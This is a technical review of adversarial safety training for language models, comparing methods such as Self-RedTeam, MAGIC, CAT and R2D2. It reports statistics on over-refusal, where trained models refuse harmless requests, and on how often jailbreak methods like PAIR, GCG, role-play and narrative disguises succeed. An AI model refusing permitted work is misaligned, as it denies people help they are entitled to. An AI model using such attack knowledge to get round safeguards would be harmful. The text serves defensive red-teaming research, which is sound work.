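Without the refusal reward, always refusing earns as much as telling the requests apart perfectly. For a real model it earns more, because real models make mistakes. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that a request is harmful, and that answering a harmful request always produces a harmful reply. The expected rewards are

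$$\text{refuse: } r_h + (2q-1)\,r_f, \qquad \text{answer: } (1-2q)(r_h + r_f)$$

so refusing pays more whenever

$$q > \frac{r_f}{r_h + 2r_f}$$

With $r_f = 0$, the defender should refuse if there is any chance that the request is harmful. With both rewards at 1, it should refuse when the probability of harm is above one third. Raising $r_f$ further moves this threshold towards one half but never past it.

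If 90% of requests were harmful, always refusing would average 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the model would gain little from learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Self-RedTeam therefore needs an even mix of seeds and an attacker that preserves their meaning.

The refusal reward depends on the accuracy of the judge model's labels. If the judge wrongly labels a harmless request as harmful, refusing earns 2 and answering earns 0. The reward therefore trains the defender to refuse any type of harmless request that the judge mislabels more than half the time. Liu and colleagues keep the refusal reward in all their ablations, so their results don't show how much over-refusal it prevents.

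### Refusals triggered by harmless features

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues that often appear in harmful requests during safety training. The model learns to associate these cues with refusal, so it also refuses harmless requests that contain them.

R2D2 trains a model on token-search attacks, and many of the harmful requests in its training data are commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and a request for bomb-making instructions in the same style. The model answered both when the requests began with "Could you please".

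On HARMLESS, a set of 40 harmless commands from Xhonneux and colleagues, the R2D2 model answered only 42.5%, while Zephyr without adversarial training answered all of them. Their second test, PoliteHarmBench, rewords harmful requests politely. The attack success rate was 12.5% for R2D2, 52.5% for Zephyr and zero for Zephyr trained with CAT, the main embedding-space method. R2D2 refused most polite harmful requests, so the bomb example is not typical. The true success rates may be higher, because the researchers found several harmful answers that the judge model had labelled safe.

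In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a model's hidden states for harmful requests, plainly harmless ones, and "pseudo-harmful" ones, which sound harmful but are not. Before adversarial training, the pseudo-harmful requests clustered with the harmless ones. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and the harmful requests, which may be why the model refused more of them.

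### Why ordinary benchmarks miss over-refusal

Chat models receive each message inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Researchers often leave the template out when they run general benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A model can then refuse many requests in normal use and still score well on the benchmark.

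Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above untrained Zephyr's 60.3%. When Xhonneux and colleagues turned the template on and asked 100 questions per subject, R2D2 refused 308 of the 5,700 questions and Zephyr refused none. They counted refusals by searching for the word "Sorry", so they may have missed refusals worded differently. ARC, a set of school science questions, is even less informative because it is scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed list of answers, so the model has no opportunity to refuse.

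Even with the template turned on, exam questions are an incomplete test for unnecessary refusals because they rarely sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. With two of the defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, the models refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions on average. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the two defences raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points respectively.

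### Utility data

CAT trains on utility data, while CAPO relies on its penalty for departing from the original model. Xhonneux and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Training | HARMLESS requests answered | MMLU questions refused, out of 5,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 100% | 5 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 100% | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 97.5% | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 65% | 20 |
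| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 90% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 100% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100% | 20 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100% | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 99% | 217 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 42.5% | 308 |

The 99% must be an error, since a single refusal among 40 requests would give 97.5%. The two tests also give conflicting results for CAT. Phi-3-mini trained with CAT refused a third of the HARMLESS requests but very few exam questions, while Zephyr trained with CAT did the reverse.

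CAT and R2D2 both use utility data from the same collection of conversations, so such data do not guarantee a helpful model. This may be because ordinary conversations contain few of the cues that trigger refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* notes that generic harmless data can improve some scores but still leave severe over-refusal on requests close in meaning to the harmful training examples.

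### Penalties and loss cut-offs

CAPO's penalty has a setting, $\beta$, that trades general ability against resistance to attack. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger shift towards refusing harmful requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues raised $\beta$ from about 0 to 0.5 on Gemma, its MMLU score rose from about 25%, the level of random guessing, to 38%. Over the same range, the loss that GCG reached fell from 6.1 to 0.8, which means the model became much easier to attack.

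Cut-offs limit how far training can push any one example. To keep the loss for harmful replies (their log-probability) from dominating CAT's training, Xhonneux and colleagues flatten the loss $L$ below a threshold $c$:

$$\tilde{L} = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } L \ge c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L & \text{if } L < c \end{cases}$$

The paper's formula has the two cases reversed, which would flatten the loss while it was still high, but its description of the method refers to limiting values below the threshold.

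For harmful replies, the cut-off $c$ is usually a log-probability of −5, or a probability of about 0.7%. Lowering the log-probability from −5 to −10 would reduce the original loss by 5 but the flattened loss by only 0.005. The loss for refusals has a cut-off of 0.5, so training does little to make a refusal more likely once its probability passes about 61%.

These safeguards can fail when the adversarial part of the loss changes. WARDEN, which gives harder attacks more weight, keeps the utility data and penalties of its base method, but Zhang and colleagues still found large changes in the share of HARMLESS requests answered. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much extra weight WARDEN gives to harder attacks.

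| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | Learned $\lambda$ | Calculated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 97.5% | 100% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
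| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 90% | 100% | not tested |

Before CAT, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 was already fairly low, at 5%, and the model answered all 40 harmless requests. CAT with a learned $\lambda$ reduced the success rate to zero, but the model then refused 14 of the harmless requests (35%). With a calculated $\lambda$, the model answered every harmless request, but the attack success rate was 4.5%, hardly lower than before training.

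Over-refusal follows no consistent pattern across models. WARDEN made CAPO refuse many more harmless requests on Zephyr but fewer on Llama 2. Some differences are also no larger than the variation between training runs. On Llama 3, for example, the published CAT model answered 85% of the requests, compared with 100% for Zhang and colleagues' reproduction. A developer therefore has to measure over-refusal on each trained model rather than infer it from results on another.

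### Harmless requests that look like attacks

Ordinary utility data rarely look like jailbreaks, so a model can refuse every role-play or hypothetical scenario and still do well on them. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC address this by also training on harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

The next table shows how often versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered two kinds of harmless prompt. XSTest's 250 prompts are short questions that sound unsafe, while the disguised prompts come from WildJailbreak and are written like jailbreaks. All the figures come from Liu and colleagues.

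| Training | XSTest | Disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Self-RedTeam without private reasoning | 98.5% | 52.8% |
| Self-RedTeam with private reasoning | 96.7% | 85.2% |
| Self-RedTeam with private reasoning and utility data | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Fixed prompts | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| Fixed prompts and utility data | 95.6% | 94.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.4% | 82.4% |

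Self-RedTeam without private reasoning appeared to be the most helpful version on XSTest, but it refused almost half of the disguised prompts. Adding utility data to the version with private reasoning made it answer more of these prompts.

Utility data do not always have this effect. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Llama whose ability to refuse had been largely removed. With private reasoning, it answered 91.8% of the disguised prompts, but adding utility data lowered this to 80.6%.

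Without utility data, self-play caused more over-refusal on Llama than training on fixed prompts did. The attacker may have produced harmful prompts that were hard to distinguish from harmless ones, which would encourage refusal. With utility data, the difference almost disappeared. Self-play also caused little over-refusal on Qwen2.5 7B, where the full method answered 96.0% of XSTest and 97.9% of the disguised prompts, compared with 94.8% and 99.2% before training.

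Rewarding an attacker for causing mistaken refusals does not always prevent them, as AdvGame's results on Llama 3.1 8B showed.

### Was the comparison with latent adversarial training fair?

The model given latent adversarial training, which attacks hidden states, had the opposite weakness to Self-RedTeam without reasoning. It answered only one of XSTest's 250 prompts, but it was not refusing everything, since it answered 82.4% of the disguised prompts. As with R2D2, training may have taught it to refuse a particular style of prompt, in this case short and direct questions.

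It is doubtful whether the 0.4% represents the method in general. Liu and colleagues do not specify which checkpoint they used in the comparison, which layers the method attacked or how they set its losses, though they say the method depends heavily on such details. On Qwen2.5 7B, the XSTest figure was 55.2%, which is still poor but far from total refusal.

Other results suggest that the method does cause over-refusal, though usually less of it. Yi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with the same targeted version of latent adversarial training and tested it on 130 pseudo-harmful requests from the OR-Bench benchmark. The trained model refused 44.6% of them, up from 10.0% before training. Dékány and colleagues also found a trade-off between robustness and over-refusal on Zephyr. A fairer comparison would tune each method on the same model until their attack success rates matched, then compare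 how many harmless requests the resulting models refused.

### Training on the model's own answers

Some newer methods reduce over-refusal by training the model on answers it already gives. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and samples four replies to each. If at least one reply is not a refusal, the method keeps the prompt and trains the model on one such reply.

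The 8-billion-parameter model in this work refused 17.5% of the time. It refused all four times on 9% of prompts, and the filter removed these, leaving 91%. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, the model would have refused all four times on only about 0.1% of them. The removed prompts account for about half of all the model's refusals, so the training data leave out the cases in which it most needs correction. A developer could ask another model to supply the missing answers.

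*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the model's own refusals instead. For harmful requests that the model refuses in plain form but answers when they are disguised, the method trains it to respond to the disguised version as it does to the plain one. The training data contain between 830 and 1,330 such examples, depending on the model. Because the model would already refuse the plain requests this way, the training should limit unnecessary changes. But since all the disguised requests in these data are harmful, the model could still learn to refuse the disguise itself. The researchers therefore check for excess refusals on XSTest and on WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts.

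### Correcting refusals after training

Yi and colleagues make part of the correction while the model is in use. They first train the model with a variant of ReFAT, the method that removes the refusal direction during training. Their post-aware calibration then tries to undo mistaken refusals by moving the hidden states of requests that only look harmful towards those of plainly harmless ones.

At each chosen layer, a small classifier estimates the probability that a hidden state $h$ belongs to a pseudo-harmful request:

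$$P = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $w$ and $b$ are learned. If $P$ is above a threshold $P_0$, calibration replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - (w\cdot h + b)}{\lVert w\rVert}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

This is the smallest shift that lowers the estimated probability to $P_0$. For example, if the score $w\cdot h + b$ is 3, the probability is about 95%. With a threshold $P_0$ of 1%, the shift lowers the score to about −4.6.

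The table gives refusal rates on the OR-Bench requests and the success rate of an attack that searches at random for tokens to complete a jailbreak template.

| Model | Refusals: untrained | Refusals: trained | Refusals: trained and calibrated | Attack success: trained | Attack success: trained and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
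| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration removed many of the extra refusals, but all three models still refused at least twice as often as before training. For Llama 3, Yi and colleagues give the final refusal rate as 36.2% in one table and 26.2% in another. ReFAT alone had a rate of 29.2%, so only the lower figure would support their claim that their method reduces over-refusal more than other adversarial methods.

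The effect on safety is also unpredictable. Yi and colleagues argue that calibration does not affect truly harmful requests, but they train the classifier only to separate pseudo-harmful requests from plainly harmless ones. A truly harmful request probably resembles the pseudo-harmful requests more than the harmless ones, so calibration could make it look harmless too. This would explain why the attack's success rate more than doubled on Mistral, but not why it fell sharply on Llama 3. They also trained the classifier on OR-Bench requests, so a test on a different benchmark would better show how well calibration generalises.

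### Which tests to run

Testing on both XSTest and the disguised harmless prompts in WildJailbreak is a good minimum, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The remaining tests cover different problems.

| Test | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| HARMLESS | 40 ordinary requests phrased as commands | Refusals of requests that sound unsafe |
| XSTest | 250 short harmless prompts that sound unsafe | Refusals triggered by role-play and other disguises |
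| WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts | Harmless prompts in the form of a jailbreak | Refusals of short, direct questions |
| OR-Bench's pseudo-harmful requests | Harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse | Refusals triggered by disguises |
| MMLU with the chat template | Exam questions | Refusals on sensitive subjects |

Developers should run these tests with the chat template on, both before and after training. They should measure attack success and over-refusal on the same checkpoint, since they could otherwise report attack success from the safest checkpoint and over-refusal from the most helpful one. PoliteHarmBench is a useful addition because it tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests when their style changes.

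OR-Bench also has a set of harmful requests, OR-Bench-Toxic, on which more refusals are better. Liu and colleagues report results on that set, so those figures do not measure over-refusal.

Tests are less informative when their prompts come from the same source as the training data. Self-RedTeam, for example, trains on plain requests from WildJailbreak, so it may score higher on that collection's disguised prompts than on prompts written by other people. Liu and colleagues note that XSTest's prompts may have become too easy for the strongest models, so a high score may not show that a model handles harder cases well.

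Small tests can also miss fairly common refusals. If a model answers all 40 HARMLESS requests, its true refusal rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. With 250 requests and no refusals, the upper limit on that rate is about 1.2%.

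## Measuring what regenerated attacks add over a fixed set

A model usually resists attacks better after training on regenerated attacks, but training on fixed data also helps. To measure what regeneration adds, researchers have to train two models that differ only in where their attacks come from. They have attempted this in ablations of Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, with conflicting results.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

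Both runs should use the same base model, harmful requests, number of training examples, compute, judge and utility data, because each of these can change the attack success rate on its own. Adding utility data to Self-RedTeam, for example, raised the rate on WildJailbreak by ten percentage points for Qwen2.5 14B. Both models should also be tested for over-refusal.

The training prompts themselves can come from four sources:

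- Plain requests have no attack applied to them.
- Fixed attacks stay the same throughout training.
- A frozen attacker writes new attacks at each step but does not learn from the defender's replies.
- An adapting attacker does learn from them.

Let $A$ be the attack success rate on one test after each kind of training. The benefit of an adapting attacker over plain requests then splits into three parts:

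$$A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{adapting}} = (A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{fixed}}) + (A_{\text{fixed}} - A_{\text{frozen}}) + (A_{\text{frozen}} - A_{\text{adapting}})$$

The first bracket is the benefit of training on attacks at all, which Xhonneux and colleagues measured for embedding attacks by running CAPO without the attack. The other two are the benefits of fresh attacks and of adaptation. If the four rates were 50%, 38%, 35% and 30%, the total benefit would be 20 points, but regeneration would account for only 8 of them, the drop from 38% to 30%. Comparing only training on plain requests with training against an adapting attacker would attribute all 20 points to regeneration.

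### Self-RedTeam against training on fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training the model only as a defender on a fixed set of prompts. The table below gives their results for Qwen2.5 14B, with utility data in both runs. The first four columns are attack success rates.

| Training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | DAN | HarmBench | Disguised harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
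| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

On WildJailbreak, fixed prompts lowered the rate by 23.7 points and self-play by a further 13.3. On DAN, self-play gave no further reduction. Self-play also made the model answer slightly fewer disguised harmless prompts. The difference is about five prompts, based on the 250 that Wen and colleagues use when following the same evaluation.

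The advantage on WildJailbreak appears in all five models that Liu and colleagues trained, but its size depends on the utility data:

| Model | Untrained | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Fixed prompts with utility data | Self-play with utility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 68.1% | 51.0% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 59.4% | 31.8% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
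| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 34.5% | 14.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 69.5% | 53.6% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

Self-play is ahead by 16 to 28 points without utility data. Adding utility data shrinks the lead on every model except the Llama version whose refusals had been removed. On the ordinary Llama, the lead is only 4.5 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Across eight checkpoints of a Llama model trained by self-play, the rate averaged 24.0%, plus or minus 8.1 points.

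The advantage also depends on the test. With utility data, self-play did slightly worse than fixed prompts on DAN for four of the five models, and the two were close on HarmBench's attacks for most models. One possible reason is that a language model wrote WildJailbreak's attacks by rewriting plain requests, as the self-play attacker does. People wrote DAN's prompts, which look quite different.

Liu and colleagues summarise the comparison on Qwen2.5 14B as a 17.33% improvement in safety, which is almost the same as the average relative change over their 11 tests. More than half of that average comes from the plain requests in WildGuardTest, where a fall from 0.3% to zero counts as a 100% improvement. Without that test, the average is about 9%.

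### Were the fixed prompts attacks?

Liu and colleagues describe the fixed data as static attacks, but their training details imply that the prompts were plain requests. All their runs draw on the same plain requests from WildJailbreak, and the run on fixed prompts has no attacker to rewrite them. The researchers reserve WildJailbreak's ready-made attacks for testing.

If so, the comparison measures all three bracketed terms of the equation together, because only the self-play defender trained on disguised requests. Some of the 13.3 points may therefore come from training on disguised requests of any kind, including a fixed set that a developer could collect once and reuse.

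This also changes how to read the training curves. The defender trained on fixed prompts soon became almost perfect, while the self-play defender improved more gradually. But each curve measures a model on its own training prompts, and the self-play prompts change as the attacker learns. Liu and colleagues attribute the fixed-prompt defender's worse results on outside tests to overfitting.

Without utility data, both defenders gave harmful replies to only 0.5% of HarmBench's plain requests on Qwen2.5 14B. These requests were new to the defender with fixed prompts, so it had learned to refuse plain requests in general rather than merely memorising its training prompts. This carried over only partly to disguised requests, and training on more plain ones would probably not have closed the gap.

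### Extra samples and training time

Self-play used 50% more training samples. It also took 44 to 48% longer without utility data. With utility data, it took about 15% longer on Qwen2.5 7B and slightly less time on Llama 3.1 8B.

The extra samples may matter less than they seem to. For every 100 seed requests, the attacker rewrites 50, and the defender replies to the 50 rewrites and to the other 50 requests unchanged. Of the resulting 150 samples, 100 are defender replies, the same number as in the run on fixed prompts. The other 50 train the model to write attacks, which could still help it recognise them because the two roles share parameters.

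A longer run on fixed prompts would show whether extra training explains the difference. Extra training seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the defender was already almost perfect on those prompts and had little left to learn from them.

### An attacker facing a frozen defender

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse ablation, in which the attacker learns and the defender stays frozen. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from late in each run into 35 tactics. Against the frozen defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8%.

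They summarise the spread with the entropy $H$ and an effective number of tactics:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = 2^H$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. Four tactics with equal shares would give an effective number of exactly 4. Self-play reached 4.6, while the attacker with a frozen defender reached only 1.9.

A frozen defender never learns to resist a tactic that works, so the attacker can keep earning rewards by repeating it. In self-play, the defender trains on the most common tactic, which makes other tactics relatively more rewarding. The attacker trained against a frozen defender also became much less faithful to its seed requests, so some of its apparent successes came from changing the request.

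Self-play seems to preserve the variety of attacks more than increase it. Its attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of the attacker with a frozen defender, but only about 4% more varied than an untrained model's. Liu and colleagues also argue that self-play finds new attacks, citing their higher perplexity under the base model (24.7 compared with 8.6). They attribute the lower figure to the attacker with a frozen defender in the main text but to the untrained model in the appendix, so it is unclear what the comparison shows.

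Training an attacker against a defender that is also learning does not guarantee varied attacks. When Wen and colleagues started MAGIC's attacker from an ordinary chat model, it came to rely on a few tactics. It developed a broader mixture if they first trained it on written examples of attacks.

Developers who use a trained attacker to build a fixed set of attacks should therefore check how varied the set is. If the attacker trained against a single frozen model, thousands of its attacks may use essentially one tactic. Liu and colleagues did not train a defender on the narrow set of attacks, so it remains uncertain how much this would weaken one.

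### A frozen attacker in MAGIC

Wen and colleagues' ablations come closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's adaptation. They train the defender on plain requests in one run, and in another on requests rewritten by a frozen attacker that was already trained on examples. In the full method, this attacker keeps learning. None of the runs uses utility data.

| Model | Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
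|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Plain requests | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adapting attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain requests | 7.3% | 51.2% | 96.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Frozen attacker | 2.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% | 19.3% |
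| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapting attacker | 28.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 24.1% |

The paper's summary table gives 12.7% instead of 2.4% for Qwen trained on plain requests. With either figure, the pattern is the reverse of Self-RedTeam's. Attacks succeeded more often after training with an adapting attacker than with a frozen one, but the model refused far fewer harmless requests.

On disguised prompts, adapting the attacker seems mainly to have made the defender less cautious. With the frozen attacker, Qwen gave harmful replies to 12.7% of attacks and failed to answer 8.4% of harmless prompts, a total of 21.1 points. With the adapting attacker, the total was 23.0. Llama's totals were 34.8 with the frozen attacker and 32.5 with the adapting one. Adding the two error rates gives them equal weight, which is arbitrary, but the totals show little sign that the model became better at telling harmful prompts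 from harmless ones. Training against the adapting attacker did give clearly better results on XSTest and AlpacaEval 2.

The attacker's reward may explain this. MAGIC rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, so an adapting attacker can search for mistaken refusals and give the defender a chance to correct them. A frozen attacker keeps writing the same kinds of harmless prompts regardless of what the defender has started to refuse.

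Utility data might provide some of this benefit with less compute. Adding it to Self-RedTeam's run on fixed prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Qwen2.5 14B from 22.5% to 35.5%. The defender trained against a frozen attacker received no utility data, so the comparison doesn't show whether an adapting attacker would still be worthwhile if both runs included it.

### Why results from different papers are hard to combine

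Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues each trained Qwen2.5 7B on plain requests from WildJailbreak without utility data, but their models behaved very differently. Liu and colleagues' model gave harmful replies to 59.4% of WildJailbreak's attacks and answered 98.5% of its disguised harmless prompts. Wen and colleagues' model gave harmful replies to 2.4% of the attacks and answered 49.6% of the harmless prompts.

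The two recipes differ in their reinforcement learning algorithm, judge and response format. Wen and colleagues also used a higher learning rate and no penalty for departing from the original model, which may have let their defender move much further towards refusal. These choices changed the result more than regenerating the attacks did in either paper, so it isn't fair to compare a loop from one paper with a fixed baseline from another.

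In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues argue that attacker and defender should learn at the same time, because taking turns can be inefficient and unstable. The AdvGame variants compared earlier on scoring and moving averages all have an attacker that learns, so they help a developer decide how to regenerate attacks, but not whether to do so.

Regenerating attacks during training should matter most against attackers who search for weaknesses in the finished model. Liu and colleagues tested their self-play models with PAIR, AutoDAN and a multi-turn attack, and Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC with five automated attacks. But neither group reports these tests for the defender it trained on fixed prompts or against a frozen attacker, so their results don't show how much regeneration adds against such attacks.

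### The case for a large fixed set

WildJailbreak, which supplied the plain requests for both sets of ablations, is also a fixed training set in its own right. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how its creators built it:

1. They collected about 16,850 harmful prompts from records of real conversations with chatbots.
2. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then had GPT-4 look for known and new tactics in the rest. This produced about 105,000 examples, which they grouped into 5,700 distinct tactics.
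3. A language model combined several tactics at a time to rewrite plain harmful requests.
4. Two filters removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent.

The final set has 262,000 prompts with responses. It covers harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form, so a model trained on it can learn not to refuse a request just because it is disguised.

Variety was the main strength of the attacks. To measure it, the creators counted how many clearly different attacks a method could find for the same request. For up to five attacks in 30 tries, the score is

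$$\mathrm{ASR}^{\times 5}_{30} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$ is the share of requests for which the method finds $i$ different successful attacks. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, WildTeaming scored 88.1%, PAIR 59.5% and AutoDAN 19.4%.

AutoDAN's score is informative because AutoDAN broke Vicuna on 89.3% of requests in the ordinary test. A method that always finds one attack but never a second, different one would score exactly 20%. Rerunning such a method during training may therefore add few new tactics, and a varied fixed set of attacks could expose the defender to more.

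The training experiments in *WildTeaming at Scale* also support large fixed sets, though they date from 2024. As the WildJailbreak training data grew, the models became steadily safer on both plain and disguised requests, without losing general ability on more than 15 other tests. Training on either type of request helped with the other, but combining them worked best. This transfer may explain why training on plain requests alone achieved almost two thirds of the total reduction on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5 14B.

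A stronger baseline for Self-RedTeam would therefore train on all four parts of WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak's own test prompts would then favour the fixed-data model, so the comparison should use attacks from other sources. Even a good result might not hold for later attacks, because the collection contains tactics that users had devised by 2024 and newer ones may work differently.

### Separating diversity from regeneration

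A loop both produces a growing variety of attacks and aims them at the defender's current weaknesses. If variety accounts for the gain, a developer could run the loop once and reuse its attacks as a fixed set.

To test whether variety alone explains the gain from regenerated attacks, one could save every attack from a training loop and train a fresh copy of the base model on them in random order, for the same number of steps. The attacks would then no longer be matched to the model's weaknesses as it trains. If the copy became as robust as the original defender, variety would be enough to explain the gain. If it did worse, the timing or targeting of the attacks would matter too. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues include this control in their ablations.

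The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes fairly close to this comparison, because they retrained the original defender on the collected attacks after each round. Their second defender therefore learned from a finished collection, yet it resisted an adaptive attack far better than the first. This suggests that a fixed set can retain much of the benefit of a loop that regenerates attacks. But building the set still required regeneration, because the attacker found the second round's attacks by searching against the first defender.

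A further test would use the saved attacks on a different base model. If they worked as well there, other developers could use the set without running the loop themselves. If not, the attacks probably depend on weaknesses specific to the first model, and each new model would need its own search.

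## Testing whether refusals hold against attacks absent from training

The ablations of Self-RedTeam and MAGIC used ready-made attacks, which don't adapt to the model being tested. To find out how far the refusals generalise, a developer has to try attacks absent from training and let the attacker adapt to the model's defences.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the model. Fix its weights, numerical precision, system prompt, chat template and sampling settings before testing begins.
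2. Hold out whole attack types and harm categories. Choose them before training, and keep every example of them out of the training data.
3. Include several languages and multi-turn conversations, in which the attacker approaches the harmful request over several messages.
4. Run adaptive attacks on the frozen model and state their budget: the attacker model, the number of attempts per request and the computing time.
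5. Count a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it.
6. Have people check the judge model's labels.

Dékány and colleagues sampled ten replies to each harmful prompt from a Llama 3 8B model trained with MixAT. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, hardly changed the average success rate, but it made it more likely that at least one of the ten replies would be harmful. A test that samples one reply per prompt would miss this increase.

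A test of whether refusals generalise to new kinds of attack must hold out whole categories, not just individual prompts. A model trained on 500 role-play attacks has already seen many similar to the next one, so role-play can serve as a test only if all of it is kept out of training. Developers may not want to release a model with that gap in its training. They can instead use the same recipe to train two models, one without the held-out category for testing and one with everything for release. The test then shows how well the recipe generalises, but the released model must still be tested with adaptive attacks of its own.

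### Fresh attacks and a stated budget

Attacks usually work best on the model they were written for. Dékány and colleagues found that 15% of PAIR attacks written for Zephyr 7B without adversarial training succeeded against a version trained with CAT. When they ran PAIR against the CAT model itself, it succeeded on 55% of requests. For GCG the figures were 2.5% and 12.5%. TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several branches of rewrites, was an exception on R2D2. It succeeded on 15% of requests when run directly against R2D2, but on 25% when its attacks on Zephyr without adversarial training were reused. Old attacks are therefore worth trying as well as new ones.

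The same attack can vary in strength between papers. Liu and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time on Qwen2.5 14B before adversarial training, whereas Dékány and colleagues report 82.5% for the same model. The attacker model, the number of attempts and the choice of requests could all contribute to the difference. The rates after training were similar, at 10.8% with Self-RedTeam and 7.5% with MixAT, but MixAT was tested against a version of PAIR that was far more effective against the original model.

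### Why an average understates the risk

Suppose ten attacks each break a different tenth of the requests. Their average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten breaks every request. Dékány and colleagues therefore report an at-least-one attack success rate. If $s_{ja}$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on request $j$ and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ requests and $A$ attacks

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{NA}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{a=1}^{A} s_{ja}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{at least one}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{a}\, s_{ja}$$

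The table applies both measures to their results on Zephyr 7B, counting plain requests as one of the seven attacks.

| Training | Average of seven attacks | Most successful attack | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 21.1% | 65% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 20.0% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Latent adversarial training | 18.6% | 30% | 52.5% |
| DualAT | 6.1% | 15% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

The averages for R2D2 and latent adversarial training differ by only 2.5 points, but their at-least-one rates differ by 25 points. R2D2's average is low because GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN rarely work against it, but an attacker would use other attacks instead.

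The at-least-one rate can't be lower than the rate of the most successful attack or higher than the sum of all the rates. Where it falls in this range depends on how much the attacks overlap in the requests they break. If the seven attacks on R2D2 had succeeded independently, together they would have broken about 87% of requests. The actual figure of 77.5% suggests that some requests are easier to break than others, whatever the attack.

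Adding another attack can raise the at-least-one rate but never lower it, so two models' rates are comparable only if both models faced the same attacks with the same budget. The rate is also a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because it covers only the attacks the testers tried.

### What a test on 40 requests can show

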